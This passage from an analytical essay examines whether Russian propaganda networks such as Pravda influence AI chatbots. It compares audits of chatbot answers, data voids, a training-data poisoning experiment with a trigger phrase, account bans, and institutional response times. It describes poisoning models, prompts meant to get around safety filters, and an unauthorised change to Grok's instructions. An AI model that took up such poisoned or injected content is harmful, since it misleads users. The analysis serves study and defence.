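NewsGuard also sells AI companies a product that filters out false claims and the sites that spread them. Its figures may still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason to want to see the questions behind them, and NewsGuard did not publish the full set.

### Data voids

The main challenge came seven months later, when *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, argued that chatbots repeat Russian claims mostly because of data voids. A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

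On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about famous claims that many news outlets had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five used obscure details from Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

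Only 21 of the answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Another count found that 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a false claim. All 34 were among the 320 answers to narrower questions, with none among the 96 about the famous claims. If the network had crowded out reliable reporting, its links should have appeared in answers about the famous claims too.

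Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda, while Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda links. The number of links is therefore a poor measure of the number of false answers.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Flooding the web with copies works best where no other sources compete with them, so the links would probably cluster around obscure subjects whether or not the operators were targeting chatbots. Operators who invent a person, such as a Danish pilot, also create a data void, because no newspaper has reported on that person. Sadeghi herself blames data voids for many of the failures.

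Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies everything, including stories that the mainstream press covers well, whereas an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a fair argument against a carefully targeted plan, but a weaker one against a low-effort plan, since an operator who can copy articles so easily may as well copy them all and see which ones chatbots pick up. The data-void side has better evidence about how the false answers arise, but its experiment could not show what the operators intended.

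### Why one study found 33 per cent and the other 5

The studies differ most in their questions. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that Pravda had spread, while Alyukov and colleagues included famous claims, which chatbots handle well. The wording probably mattered too. NewsGuard's staff usually write as a particular kind of user, such as a worried parent, and Alyukov and colleagues say some of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to get around safety filters. Their own prompts were neutral yes-or-no questions.

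They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. Sadeghi says the chatbots repeated the claims "as fact". Without the full prompts and scoring rules, outsiders can't tell who is right.

NewsGuard's ten chatbots included smaller services, such as You.com and Inflection's Pi, that Alyukov and colleagues did not test. The companies also had nearly seven weeks between the two studies to react to bad publicity. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other Russian sources.

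Neither figure is a good estimate of how often ordinary users get false answers, because the 416 answers come from only 13 questions and NewsGuard's one-third figure comes from 15 stories.

### Later audits

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, deliberately varying the wording (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24 per cent of answers to questions that demanded evidence for one. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. These figures count citations, and an accurate answer can cite RT, for example to report what the Russian government claims.

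In July 2026 the British think tank Demos asked five models, in English, French and German, about 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU and US sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it in 2021, and Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* calls it a fake.

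All five models cited the foundation favourably. Of their answers, 16.6 per cent endorsed its claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

OpenAI and Mistral objected to the choice of models. OpenAI said Demos had used a retired model that was available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. The objection is reasonable, because a finished product may search differently and have extra safeguards. The results are more relevant to businesses that build their own services on such models than to people who use ChatGPT.

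The same month, NPR and NewsGuard ran the most useful comparison of chatbots and search engines. They took 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions and debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an outright failure when an answer did not challenge the falsehood at all, or when every relevant link on the first page of search results repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

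Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, so a chatbot's errors matter most where they exceed a search engine's. In 2026, chatbots with web access did slightly better than search engines, while AI summaries did worse. Google objected that the questions used in the comparison were "rare" and unlike normal use.

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) reports much higher figures. Its researchers put questions based on known data voids to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Both models repeated a false or contested claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, but an answer counted as repeating the claim even if it included a warning. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation, much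 as a careful newspaper might have done.

A stricter count includes only answers that presented the claim as true. These made up 48 per cent of Mistral's answers that repeated the claim and 28 per cent of Claude's, or roughly 34 and 20 per cent of all their answers. The answers were also inconsistent. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its replies ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to confirming it as fact.

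| Audit | Questions | Systems | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 10 chatbots | Story repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, both famous and obscure | 4 chatbots | False claim supported | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15, in 5 languages | 4 chatbots | Russian state-attributed source cited | 18% |
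| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet, in 3 languages | 5 models | Claim endorsed, repeated or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30, about 15 false stories | 6 chatbots | Story not fully debunked | About 25% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Known data voids | 2 models | Claim repeated, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

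The rates are highest where researchers deliberately chose subjects with little reliable coverage, which supports the data-void explanation. Readers cannot tell from these rates whether chatbots have improved since 2025, because no two audits in the table asked the same questions and counted the same thing.

Language may matter for the same reason. Sadeghi reports that chatbots in tests were especially likely to cite Pravda in Finnish, Norwegian, Gaelic and other languages with relatively little reliable material online. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, but all five have large news industries.

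Blocking known propaganda sites seems to remove the links more reliably than the claims. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared in one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim changed little (10 and 13), though 34 answers are too few to rule out a real effect. In NewsGuard's May 2025 test, the stories also outlasted the links to Pravda. A reliable page that debunks the claim may do more good than a block, but only if someone has already written one.

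### Text absorbed in training

These audits mostly tested what chatbots find when they search, so they are weak evidence about training. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked at training more directly by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000, still a tiny share of an archive that gathers roughly two billion items a month.

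Text in the Common Crawl web archive does not necessarily end up in a model's training data, because developers filter out duplicates and low-quality text. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model the first sentence of known articles to see whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

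The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not detect them. Reciting an article also doesn't mean that a model will present its claims as true. A model may be able to complete RT's text and still answer that the story is false when someone asks about the laboratories.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to alter the behaviour of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The experiment is often cited as proof that poisoning is easy. Common Crawl already holds 160 times as many Pravda articles as the experiment required, but that alone does not show that Russia has more than it needs.

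The experiment tested something much simpler than a political opinion, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. Almost no other text contained the phrase, so nothing in the training data taught the model to respond differently. False claims about Ukraine would appear in the training data alongside a great deal of accurate reporting. The model would also have to repeat the false claim in answer to ordinary questions, worded in many ways and without a trigger phrase.

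The experiment does give reason to worry about obscure subjects, because an attacker may have written nearly everything that mentions an invented name, just as with a trigger phrase. Nobody has shown that 250 articles about a fictional Jepp Hansen would make a model present him as real, but an attacker would have a better chance with him than with the history of Crimea. Training data can also help defenders. NPR reports research by Morgan Wack and others suggesting that models may handle false claims much better when the data includes fact-checks of them.

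### Who asks the question

A campaign to wear people down has to reach them repeatedly, including those who would rather not listen, but a chatbot mostly answers people who ask. This limits what an operator can do through retrieval, because chatbots are least reliable on obscure subjects, which few people ask about.

Breaking news is the main exception, because a subject can be both popular and poorly covered for a few hours, as Talarico was on the morning of 21 October. Even then, most people who asked about the accusation had probably already heard it, from the video or from someone who had watched it. Storm-1516 still needed an audience on X before many people would ask a chatbot about it.

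Spreading false claims through chatbots saves an operator much of the cost of delivery, because the chatbot company supplies the audience and there are no false accounts to replace. The Ukrainian outlet Espreso reports research that counted at least 300,000 visits referred by chatbots to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last three months of 2025. Those visits were only a fraction of the sites' traffic, and they do not show that the visitors believed what they read.

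None of the audits measured whether people believed the false answers. The persuasion experiments suggest that a false answer could well convince its reader, since participants were very bad at noticing which of an AI's claims were untrue. But the phased model depends on people being too frightened, tired or divided to resist, and one wrong answer about a candidate or a village doesn't put them in that state.

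Chatbots therefore add a channel to an influence operation, but an operator who wants soldiers to abandon their posts or a public to accept new rulers must still slowly wear people down, as the phased model describes. An operator who wants to influence a single decision, such as a vote next week, may not need to do this, but that was already true for operators using well-timed forgeries.

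## Whether slow institutions still favour the attacker

A short campaign can still exploit institutional friction, the time officials take to agree and act. A forgery aimed at next week's vote has to last only a few days, so each day the authorities spend deciding how to respond helps the forger. In 2016 Captain John Chambers, an instructor at the US Military Academy at West Point, tried to show how much this delay helps an attacker.

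### Four Russian phases inside one American phase

*Countering Gray-Zone Hybrid Threats* (Chambers, 2016) compares the eight Russian phases described by Bērziņš with the six, numbered 0 to 5, that American military planners used. Phase 0, "Shape", covers routine activity meant to deter adversaries and reassure allies. The first four Russian phases, which include the bribery of officials and the arrival of militants, all fall within Phase 0, so half of the Russian sequence is over before American planning moves to the next phase, "Deter". That phase corresponds to the fifth Russian phase, when the attacker imposes blockades and a no-fly zone.

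The Defense Department leads in a conventional war but often does not in Phase 0, when it needs a shared understanding of events with the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council. The Army also needs the president's approval to run an unconventional warfare campaign, such as support for a local resistance. Chambers thinks officials are unlikely to authorise anything until the threat is clear, and by then the attacker may already have what it wanted.

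He imagines a campaign in Latvia in which a late response might make things worse. Russia stirs up protests, disrupts the economy, discredits the government, bribes officers, and then floods the Russian-speaking population with stories of atrocities. If American troops arrived at that point, they would look like an army coming to seize territory, and Russia could respond with a no-fly zone to protect its "compatriots".

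The chart itself is weak evidence because it matches kinds of activity and contains no dates. An analyst could remove the mismatch by dividing Phase 0 into four, without making officials act any faster. Chambers concedes that the Russian phases may overlap and take months or years, which could give even a slow bureaucracy time to respond. He is also inconsistent about when the United States could act. In one passage he says it would struggle to do so before the fifth Russian phase, and in another he suggests the fourth, which he calls the "sweet spot" for a response. But his argument about approvals doesn't depend on how anyone counts the phases.

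### Why ambiguity adds to the delay

When tanks cross a border, every ministry sees the same thing, but in a covert campaign each institution sees only a fragment that may have an innocent explanation. The police see a protest, the central bank sees a cyberattack, and the foreign ministry sees a hostile newspaper article. Somebody has to connect these fragments before anyone can ask for authority to act.

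The attacker's denials make agreement harder. Fedyk (2017), in *Russian "New Generation" Warfare*, points out that NATO's promise of collective defence applies when there is an armed attack, and Russia deliberately blurs the line between military and non-military action. Allies may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an armed attack has taken place.

The need for unanimity makes this much worse. Suppose each of four agencies has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a campaign by a certain week. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all four have recognised it by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If the decision belonged to a single agency, the chance would be 80 per cent.

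Fedyk and Chambers agree that American procedure is too slow, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both take the eight phases from Bērziņš and draw on David Maxwell, a retired American special forces colonel.

Fluent AI-written text makes it harder to tell who is behind a campaign, though AI also helps defenders search large amounts of text for signs of a common author. But faster analysis removes only part of the delay. Even if software finds a suspicious network in an hour, ministers must still agree on who is behind it, and one of them must have the authority to respond.

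### How long responses have taken

An AI company has fewer steps to take than a government. Its investigators notice an account, work out what the user is doing, and close the account, without having to persuade another agency or an ally. A government has to carry out much the same investigation, then agree on a public attribution, a sanction or a court case.

A company and several governments acted against Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, so their responses can be compared. The table also includes a fake ballot video from the 2024 American election and two operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026.

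| Target | Under way by | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | May 2022 | Meta removed accounts, September 2022 | 4 months |
| Doppelganger | May 2022 | EU sanctioned the contractors, July 2023 | 14 months |
| Doppelganger | May 2022 | US authorities seized 32 web domains, September 2024 | 28 months |
| Fake ballot video | 24 October 2024 | US agencies blamed Russia, 25 October 2024 | 1 day |
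| Invented Iranian journalists | July 2025 | OpenAI announced bans, October 2026 | 15 months |
| Dark Clark's email to schools | May 2026 | OpenAI announced bans, October 2026 | 5 months |

Meta acted against Doppelganger much faster than either government, but the fastest response in the table came from a government. When a video seemed to show someone destroying votes for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, local officials called it a fake within hours, and American intelligence and security agencies named Russia the next day. They were only making a statement, which requires much less proof than a sanction and doesn't need a judge's approval.

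OpenAI's times look poor, but they are upper limits, because it may have banned the accounts before it announced the bans, and the operators may have started without ChatGPT. A company can close an account in seconds, but that is of little use during the months when nobody has noticed the account. The company's advantage is in the steps between discovering an account and acting on it.

An AI company can also pass on what it finds, as OpenAI did to Meta in the case of the International Burke Institute. Brandt, who used to run the American government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies can see activity that governments and social media platforms may miss, and wants them to publish regular reports. But OpenAI could only close the accounts that promoted the institute's website. It had no power over the site, which was still live and adding material when Brandt wrote.

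### What happened to the American agencies

In 2025 and 2026 the United States closed or reduced most of the bodies that had helped it respond quickly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes the cuts, describes most of these changes in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026).

| Body | Earlier work | What happened |
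|---|---|---|
| State Department counter-disinformation office | Countered Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda | Closed in April 2025 |
| FBI task force on foreign influence | Investigated operations; warned states and social media companies | Closed early in 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated the spy agencies' work on influence threats | Scaled back; many duties went to other offices |
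| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped states protect elections | Lost about a third of its staff |
| Election Security Group of the NSA and Cyber Command | Acted against foreign operators | Still dormant in April 2026 |

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, justified the first closure on free speech grounds, accusing the office of working to "silence and censor" Americans, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US shuts down office combating Russian disinformation, Rubio says*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). A government office that judges what is propaganda can misuse that power. That risk is a reason to restrict what such an office may do at home, but a much weaker reason to stop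 tracking Russian operators abroad.

The spy agencies kept some capacity. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that two officials would share the job of coordinating work on election threats. For months before that, it was unclear whether anyone held the job, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). A spokesperson for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told Nextgov that its briefings were "on par" with those of earlier election years.

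Democrats in Congress disagreed. In a letter of 9 June, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) complained that the FBI and CISA had not provided the briefings it requested, and that the executive branch had taken "no meaningful steps" to coordinate information sharing and incident response between agencies. In July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) said they had received a single staff-level briefing on threats to the election. These are opposition politicians, but they were in a position to know which briefings they had received.

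The Election Security Group's absence is less conclusive. General Joshua Rudd, the new head of the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators that he did not think the group existed yet but that he was prepared to set it up, according to a CNN story carried by the Texas television station KVIA. The two organisations have other ways to track foreign threats, but former officials said the group would normally have been staffed and briefing Congress by then.

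CISA changed most visibly. In 2024 it ran a war room to share information with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours. Two years later it was "largely absent", according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency and could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026).

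CISA did not answer press questions about the fake accusation against James Talarico in October 2026. The contrast with the ballot video is suggestive, although officials can check a claim about ballots more easily than an accusation about a candidate's past. It also fits the reporting in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which cites sources who described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some states had started to build their own defence networks by July. States can act without waiting for the federal government, but they lack its intelligence agencies.

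Institutional friction depends on political choices, and a government can reduce or increase it within two years. Chambers treated slowness as a feature of large bureaucracies, but the American cuts made the bureaucracy smaller and apparently made coordination harder, because they split one centre's tasks among several offices.

The EU has moved in the other direction, though not towards a single authority. Its diplomatic service tracks foreign information campaigns, and since 2019 an alert system has let member states share what they find. The Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to fine large platforms that fail to deal with risks to elections. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "European Democracy Shield", with a new centre to pool the knowledge of EU bodies and national governments. These arrangements should do more to help the EU recognise campaigns quickly than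 to help it act on them quickly. EU sanctions still require member governments to agree unanimously, and investigations of platforms can take a long time.

### What a company cannot stop

People whose accounts are banned can open new ones. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) listed Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI had first exposed in August 2024, under "recidivist influence activity". That October, OpenAI's next report under the same title linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned in 2024. It also described Chinese-language users who worked on phishing and malware with ChatGPT while asking about doing more with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Bans delayed these operators somewhat and forced them to adapt, but did not make them give up.

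Operators who run open-weight models, as Storm-1516 probably did, avoid bans. A company can correct a hosted chatbot for all its users at once, but it cannot update a model that somebody has already downloaded. Company action therefore works best against operators who are careless or want the convenience of a commercial product.

A company also decides for itself what counts as manipulation. American prosecutors needed a judge's approval to seize Doppelganger's web domains, whereas OpenAI needs nobody's approval to close an account, so it can move quickly but its mistakes may go uncorrected.

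OpenAI's treatment of Stop News shows the value of a second opinion. OpenAI rated the operation 3 in 2024, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with several websites based in Britain. Independent researchers and VIGINUM, a slower French public agency with no product to defend, then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI acknowledged a year later.

### The attacker's own bureaucracy

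Chambers compares an agile Russia with a slow America, but Russian campaigns have their own friction. Doppelganger was the work of contractors, chiefly a Moscow company called the Social Design Agency. The US Justice Department released an FBI agent's affidavit when it seized the campaign's domains in September 2024. In it, the agent describes the company as working under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration, in particular Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff. The evidence includes project proposals and notes of meetings with officials, and it shows contractors making plans and reporting progress to clients.

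Internal documents from the same company reached European news organisations that month, including a claim that its network had produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That figure measures output, which a contractor can increase without persuading anyone. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the company misled the Kremlin as well as the West. It used Western reports exposing its work as evidence that the work was effective, which helped it justify its budget. Investigators may therefore have helped keep a weak campaign funded by publicising it.

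Exaggerated reports are a serious problem for Bērziņš's eight phases, because the attacker has to know that one phase has worked before starting the next. If every contractor reports success whatever happens, the attacker's leaders can't tell whether a phase has worked.

AI may make this worse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) records that the Chinese operators who campaigned against American data centres, like the Dark Clark operators, had ChatGPT write and polish their work reports. Operators can easily use a language model to turn a week of ignored posts into a professional account of progress, and their superiors then need longer to find out what happened.

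Several Russian organisations also do similar work. Investigators connect Storm-1516 with military intelligence and Doppelganger with the Presidential Administration. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, writes that the late Wagner leader's influence network has reportedly passed to the SVR, the foreign intelligence service. Rival agencies may duplicate each other's work or compete for money. But an agency that doesn't wait for the others can act sooner, and a campaign meant to cause confusion doesn't need much coordination. Friction between agencies hurts the attacker most in a long sequence where each stage relies on the last.

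Dependence on foreign AI has been a smaller obstacle. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, as Bot Mutiny notes, but the Dark Clark operators used VPNs to get around that. The Chinese campaign used American models to attack American AI, a choice that OpenAI called "ironic" and could not explain, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*. In both cases the operators got the text they wanted but exposed their internal reports to an American company. Operators can avoid this by using a domestic or open-weight model, though it may be less capable or less convenient.

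### When AI agents do the institution's work

A government could try to respond faster by giving more of the work to AI agents. One agent could collect reports, another could compare them, and a third could draft a warning or order a website blocked. Work that takes officials days might take the agents minutes. But replacing officials also removes people who might have noticed that a report was false.

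Suppose a forged report has a 20 per cent chance of getting past any one reviewer. If three people check it independently, it has a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2³) of getting past all three. If three copies of the same model check it in the same way, they will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance could stay close to 20 per cent. Different models would help, but perhaps less than different people would, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

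Models defer too readily to named authorities, so a chain of similar agents may also accept a forged message at every step. An official might phone the supposed source to check, but an agent could do so only if someone has designed the procedure that way.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. The company said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, getting around its review process. Because everyone was using the same system, one change affected them all, but xAI could also stop the behaviour quickly for everyone. The company then added friction, with further checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

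AI models have an advantage over human institutions because they can be corrected centrally. Retraining every officer who believes a false report may take months, while a developer can update a hosted model in a day. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a shared fault can be hard to notice. If every office consults the same model and gets the same wrong answer, the answer will look well confirmed, without the disagreement that might have warned people of the error.

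### When delay is worth its cost

Chambers and Fedyk regard delay as a weakness, and they are right when the attacker needs only a short head start. But delay can protect against reflexive control. A commander who has to wait for a second report before moving his reserves may lose a few hours, but he may also discover that the enemy staged the threat.

A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. An extra check is worth making when:

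chance the alarm is false × chance the check reveals it × cost of acting wrongly > chance the alarm is real × days of delay × daily cost of waiting

Suppose an alarm has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and a two-day check would reveal a false alarm three times out of four. If the response is to move troops, a mistake might do 1,000 units of harm, and each day of waiting might do 50 if the alarm is real. Checking first would then prevent an expected 150 units of harm and cause 80, so the government should check. If the response is to suspend an account, a mistake might do 10 units of harm and each day of waiting 5. Checking first would then prevent 1.5 units and cause 8, so the platform should suspend the account now and check afterwards. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic, because restoring an account is easier than reversing a military deployment.

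Slow institutions therefore favour the attacker mainly where the right response is easy to carry out and reverse, such as a public warning, a suspended account or a note attached to a chatbot's answer. Current arrangements partly reflect this, since companies can suspend accounts but only governments can impose sanctions or send soldiers. The American cuts were misplaced because they weakened the bodies that issued warnings and shared information, work in which speed matters most and mistakes are easiest to correct.

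Chambers wanted the Army to prepare campaign plans that every relevant agency had already approved, so that officials would not have to start negotiating during a crisis. Chambers's *Owning the gray zone* adds that the money and equipment should be in place too. Agencies would still deliberate, but at a time when delay does little harm. This would also work for AI agents if people decided in advance which steps the agents could take alone. But if the plan has fixed conditions, an opponent who learns what evidence triggers the response can try to supply it, so the plan still needs someone who can refuse to carry it out.
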